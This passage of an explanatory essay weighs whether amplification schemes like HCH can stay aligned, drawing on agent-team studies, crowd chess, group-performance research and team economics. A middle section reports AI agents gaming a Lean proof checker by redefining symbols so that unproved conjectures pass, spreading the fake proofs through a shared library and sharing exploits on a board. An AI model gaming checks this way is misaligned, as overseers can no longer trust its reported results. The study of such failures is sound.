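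A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI had little confidence that a much stronger successor would behave well just because a weak model did. He also still doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could do the hardest thinking without becoming dangerous as a whole. Another participant noted that a model trained on human writing learns both to condemn lying and to lie.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow point, since useful imitation clearly did not require a superintelligence. But after imitation, developers train models with rewards for passing tests, and the X-and-only-X problem then applies again.

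### What happens in teams of AI agents

Researchers can now observe whether well-behaved AI agents stay well behaved in groups. These agents are language models that companies have trained to behave well, with mixed success, whereas HCH consists of copies of one trusted person. If a group of agents behaves badly, the cause may therefore be the agents themselves as much as the way they are organised.

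In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues tested cooperative teams of such agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it along. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was named safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification.

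This supports Yudkowsky's claim that good members don't guarantee a good whole, but for a different reason from his. The agents could often see the problem but didn't deal with it. This also suggests that a designer could fix part of the trouble by organising HCH differently, with some copies given the sole task of looking for harm.

Agents at Google DeepMind had a harder time correcting one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group working on mathematical problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true, without changing its text, by redefining the symbols in it. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

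According to the technology site tbreak, the group had honestly solved 37 problems before this, and then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They audited the false proofs, warned others and proposed stricter checks. Under Yudkowsky's first premise, good intentions have no effect without understanding. These whistleblowers understood what was wrong but still could not stop the cheating, because the platform gave them no power to remove a proof.

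The trick spread through the library much as a persuasive message spreads through Wentworth's tree, except that it needed the approval of a checker rather than a reader. It is less clear how much such contact corrupts agents that would otherwise have behaved well. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Copies of a trustworthy person might never look for ways to cheat. But if one of them gave in to a bad argument, there would be no whistleblowers with a different character to object.

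## What do real organisations show?

Outside his critique of Christiano's plan, Yudkowsky used two kinds of organisation as analogies. In a 2018 comment on Zhu's FAQ, he imagined voters electing representatives they believe to be only slightly smarter than themselves. Those representatives elect slightly smarter ones, and so on up to the top of government. Yudkowsky saw no clear reason why this would produce a better government, free of exploitative politicians. If nobody knows how to make politicians less corruptible, adding more rounds of elections doesn't supply that knowledge.

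Small losses add up along such a chain. If each election has a 95% chance of choosing someone who still serves the original voters, the chance that ten in a row all do so is only about 60%. But these voters must judge candidates who are smarter than they are, whereas Christiano gives his overseer assistants so that it stays smarter than the agent it trains. The analogy holds only if the assistants fail to provide that advantage.

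Christiano replied that some methods need constant repair as they grow and others don't. He compared his aim to a cryptography library, which takes work to build and needs fixes the first few times users demand more security. After that, users can keep the same algorithms and raise the security setting as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment scales this well at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it doesn't.

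Yudkowsky's other analogy is the corporation. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, rejects the claim that corporations are already superintelligences. An agent is "efficient" relative to a person if that person can't predict the direction of its errors or think of a better strategy for reaching its goals. Short-term share prices come close to meeting the first condition, since hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over a month. Corporations meet neither condition, because a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many outsiders had known for years to be a mistake.

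How much a corporation outperforms its individual members depends on the task. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player and let that person play.

A commenter objected that most arguments about superintelligence don't depend on anything as strong as efficiency. HCH doesn't either, because an overseer only has to outperform the agent it is checking. The Go example is more relevant to Yudkowsky's doubts about capability, since it describes a task where adding people soon stops helping.

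### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game against anyone who wanted to join over the internet. Each side had about a day per move. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 recommended moves for the World team, which played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part over four months, and Kasparov won on move 62.

Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95% of the thousands of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular analysts. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, collected their suggestions and refutations in a single tree of analysis, which worked rather like the shared memory in strong HCH. The World followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

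The game was close, and later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54. Three of the four coaches recommended moves that would have held the draw, but Krush and others on the bulletin board preferred a pawn move that lost by force, and it won the vote. Even then the win was hard to find. Marko and Haworth report that Kasparov was up to 83 moves from checkmate, and that he missed the winning route in his own analysis just after the game. Four moves later, an e-mail failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the regular analysts knew would lose quickly.

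The World's members had proposed the right moves, but the group lost because it trusted the wrong person at that point, after forty moves on which trusting her had worked well.

One game is weak evidence about groups in general. Suppose Kasparov, playing White, would beat an equal in 30% of games and a clearly weaker opponent in 60%. His win then only doubles the odds that the World was the weaker player. Kasparov also admitted reading the World's public discussions during the game, and both sides used computers.

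Other crowds have done worse and better. Anatoly Karpov easily beat one in 1996. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew with a team of more than 143,000 people in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played a variant of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. The team had five coaches, and Carlsen said that after the opening it didn't give him a single chance.

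A team from the website Chessgames.com did better still. When Sandler and Chessgames.com World Team (2011) described its record in *Correspondence Chess*, it had won three games and drawn three against very strong players, without losing any. Its members relied heavily on chess programs, but their opponents could use them too. They usually had two or three days for each move and used the time to divide up the analysis. One opponent insisted on a day per move, which undermined what they considered their main strength, the ability to organise themselves. They also tended to play openings badly, perhaps because many people voted for a favourite opening and then stopped taking part.

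These teams had many members who mostly shared a goal, as HCH would. But their members differed greatly in skill, and the best analysts worked on a game for months. Nobody has matched Kasparov against thousands of equally good players who each see the board for one day.

### Groups and their best members

A group can easily beat its average member without thinking better than its best one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists seven studies, most of them from before 1960, in which groups usually did better than individuals. For example, Shaw found in 1932 that groups of four solved puzzles much more often than people working alone. But if each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four independent people will solve it, so a group can do that well just by recognising the right answer when a member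 finds it.

Shaw also found that on the hardest problems, the suggestions groups rejected were usually wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. A fresh copy in HCH could catch a slip in the same way, but not a mistake caused by something the original person doesn't know, because no copy would know it either.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues made the harder comparison, between groups and the best of the same number of individuals, in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006). They told 760 students that the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, participants proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, and guessed what one letter stood for. Students worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best individuals, while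 pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. Groups of five did no better than groups of three.

In *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,200 people to assign students to rooms so as to satisfy as many preferences as possible without breaking certain rules. The researchers made some versions harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Everyone first worked alone and was then randomly assigned either to join a group or to continue alone. On simple versions, the groups did worse than their best members would have done alone. On complex versions, the groups were about as fast as the fastest individual and got more value out of each minute than the most efficient one, but the highest-scoring individuals still found better solutions.

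Both studies count against the idea that a group can never outthink its best member, and they contradict the idea that groups do well only on easy problems. But in both, a handful of different people could see the whole problem and discuss it freely, and a participant could check a proposal against definite rules. HCH would have far more members, and each would see only a small part of the problem.

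The gain from numbers alone also shrinks quickly. Suppose people independently propose ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, and the group always recognises the best one. On average, the best of 100 ideas will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Increasing the group from 100 people to a million therefore less than doubles how far the best idea is above the mean. A group can do better than this if its members build on each other's ideas, but the calculation also assumes perfect judgement. When AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, so a committee of experts might have voted it down.

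### Do bureaucracies fail because of incentives?

In 2022 Wentworth argued that HCH would fail for the same reasons as real bureaucracies, though he warned that he was giving his uncharitable intuitions and not his considered view. Defenders of HCH had said that its members, unlike bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too. He thought the main difficulty was a shortage of good "interfaces", meaning ways to divide a problem so people can work on the parts separately.

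Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who doesn't know the law writing a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same at technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. He argued that businesses have strong financial reasons to solve this problem but still have no general solution. He also cited the poor results of Ought's relay experiment as evidence for his view.

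Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident. He said that economic theories of why firms and markets work badly all depend on participants having different interests, and that most of the inefficiencies in the models disappear without that assumption. Copies of one person would not compete for promotion or hide their mistakes to protect a bonus. HCH would also have almost unlimited free labour to use for coordination.

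One of Wentworth's two replies was that if more coordination would fix organisations, he expected them to spend much more of their budgets on it. Their failure to do so suggested that the benefits run out quickly. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that managers may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence. That would be a conflict of interests, and HCH is supposed to have none.

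His other reply concerned credit assignment, or working out whose contribution caused a success or failure. People have reasons to claim more credit than they deserve, but Wentworth thought the lack of information mattered at least as much. Even if nobody lies, a manager who knows little about a subject may be unable to tell which specialist did good work. Prices help with a similar problem by showing how much people value something, and they would still do so if everyone shared the same goal.

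Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the COVID pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about who could do what. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although everyone trusted the others to report honestly, the charge saved a lot of argument. Wei Dai agreed that prices carry information in such cases. He added that people with different interests also have a reason to distort prices, and that estimating costs carefully is less of a burden for a group with free labour.

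He then asked how Wentworth could learn anything about a group without conflicting interests from real institutions, which are full of them. Wentworth pointed to the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. Their members mostly shared a goal and weren't trying to manipulate who got credit, but they had "no shortage" of coordination problems. These companies resemble HCH in their common purpose, but they lack its identical members, short working lives and unlimited staff. They show that shared goals alone don't prevent coordination problems, but they don't answer Wei Dai's question of why shared goals and unlimited free labour together would not be enough.

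Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also suggested that training 20 people to follow an elaborate procedure takes about 20 times as much effort as training one, whereas a designer who reuses one AI model needs to teach it only once. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if it was so important, advocates should make testing such procedures on people a high priority. Shah also noted that after 100 rounds in which each agent can consult two others, the final agent would approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 members, far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth replied that in practice a bureaucracy's problems get worse as it grows. He thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone. He expected a larger supply of copies to do fine too, but mainly because they would not use very many of themselves.

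A commenter who had worked on engineering teams wrote that ten people can design a better product than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps, which people in a large tree could not do. The overlap matters because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

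Joe Collman had made an objection much like Wei Dai's in a comment on an earlier post by Wentworth. He argued that much of the friction in a bureaucracy comes from differing values, assumptions and incentives, and that members of strong HCH could adopt whatever structure worked best. They might pass the original question unchanged to many separate teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another. More than 99% of their labour could go into avoiding mistakes. In his view, Wentworth had shown that HCH would be inefficient but not that it would be incapable.

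Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a person who can't tell real expertise from impressive fakery probably can't tell who else could, so hiring more advisers repeats the problem. Collman remained fairly confident that a carefully chosen team, acting together as the human in HCH, would find a way around this. He was less sure about the trained systems that would approximate HCH, since they would not have the resources for such elaborate structures.

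### What economists say about a shared goal

During the exchange, Wentworth remarked that economists explain prices and credit by assuming that people have different goals, although neither prices nor credit seems to require that assumption. He called this a notable gap in economic theory. But *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, is about groups whose members want exactly the same thing. In its models, people disagree about what to do only because they know different facts.

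A small example shows how this works. Two managers run two factories for the same firm. Manager 1 learns how far demand at the first factory is above or below normal, x₁, and manager 2 learns the same for the second, x₂. The two numbers are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each manager then decides how far to raise or lower output, a₁ or a₂, and the firm gains

2x₁a₁ + 2x₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

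Here q, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra output at one factory reduces the value of extra output at the other. If the managers can't talk, each does best by setting output equal to local demand, and the average gain is 2. If both managers know the demand at each factory, the best plan gives an average gain of 2/(1 − q²). When q is 0, this is also 2, so talking adds nothing. When q is 0.5 the gain is about 2.7, and when q is 0.9 it is about 10.5.

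So even perfectly aligned members can lose most of the possible benefit if their tasks depend on one another and they can't share what they know. This supports Wentworth's view of organisations, although it contradicts his broad remark about economics. The example doesn't address his narrower point that he knew of no mathematics showing that a group with one goal would end up using prices internally.

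The model also partly supports Wei Dai, because the loss disappears if communication takes no time or effort. Extra copies in HCH could gather and summarise any amount of material. But if a decision depends on 10,000 pages and a member can read only 100 in the one day available, somebody else must choose what to leave out, possibly without knowing what will turn out to matter.

Luis Garicano studied another kind of cooperation in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). His model also ignores conflicts of interest. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who know how to solve rarer ones. Suppose 100 workers each meet one problem a day, and together they solve 80 and pass up 20. If each problem takes a specialist a quarter of a day, five specialists have time for all 20. If they solve 16, a single expert has time for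 the remaining four.

The arrangement reduces the learning needed, because 100 workers don't have to study problems they rarely meet. Workers should learn less and ask more if communication becomes easier, and solve more problems themselves if learning becomes easier. The hardest problems go to the people who know most, but the model does not explain how the organisation could solve a problem that nobody in it knows how to solve.

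The copies in HCH start with none of these differences in knowledge. If one copy can't solve a problem, passing it to another with the same knowledge and the same amount of time helps only if the second copy learns something new or splits the problem further. A human specialist can study for ten years and then answer questions for thirty. In strong HCH, a copy could perhaps study for most of its day, and others could return to its saved state with any number of questions, but it would still know only what it could learn in a day.
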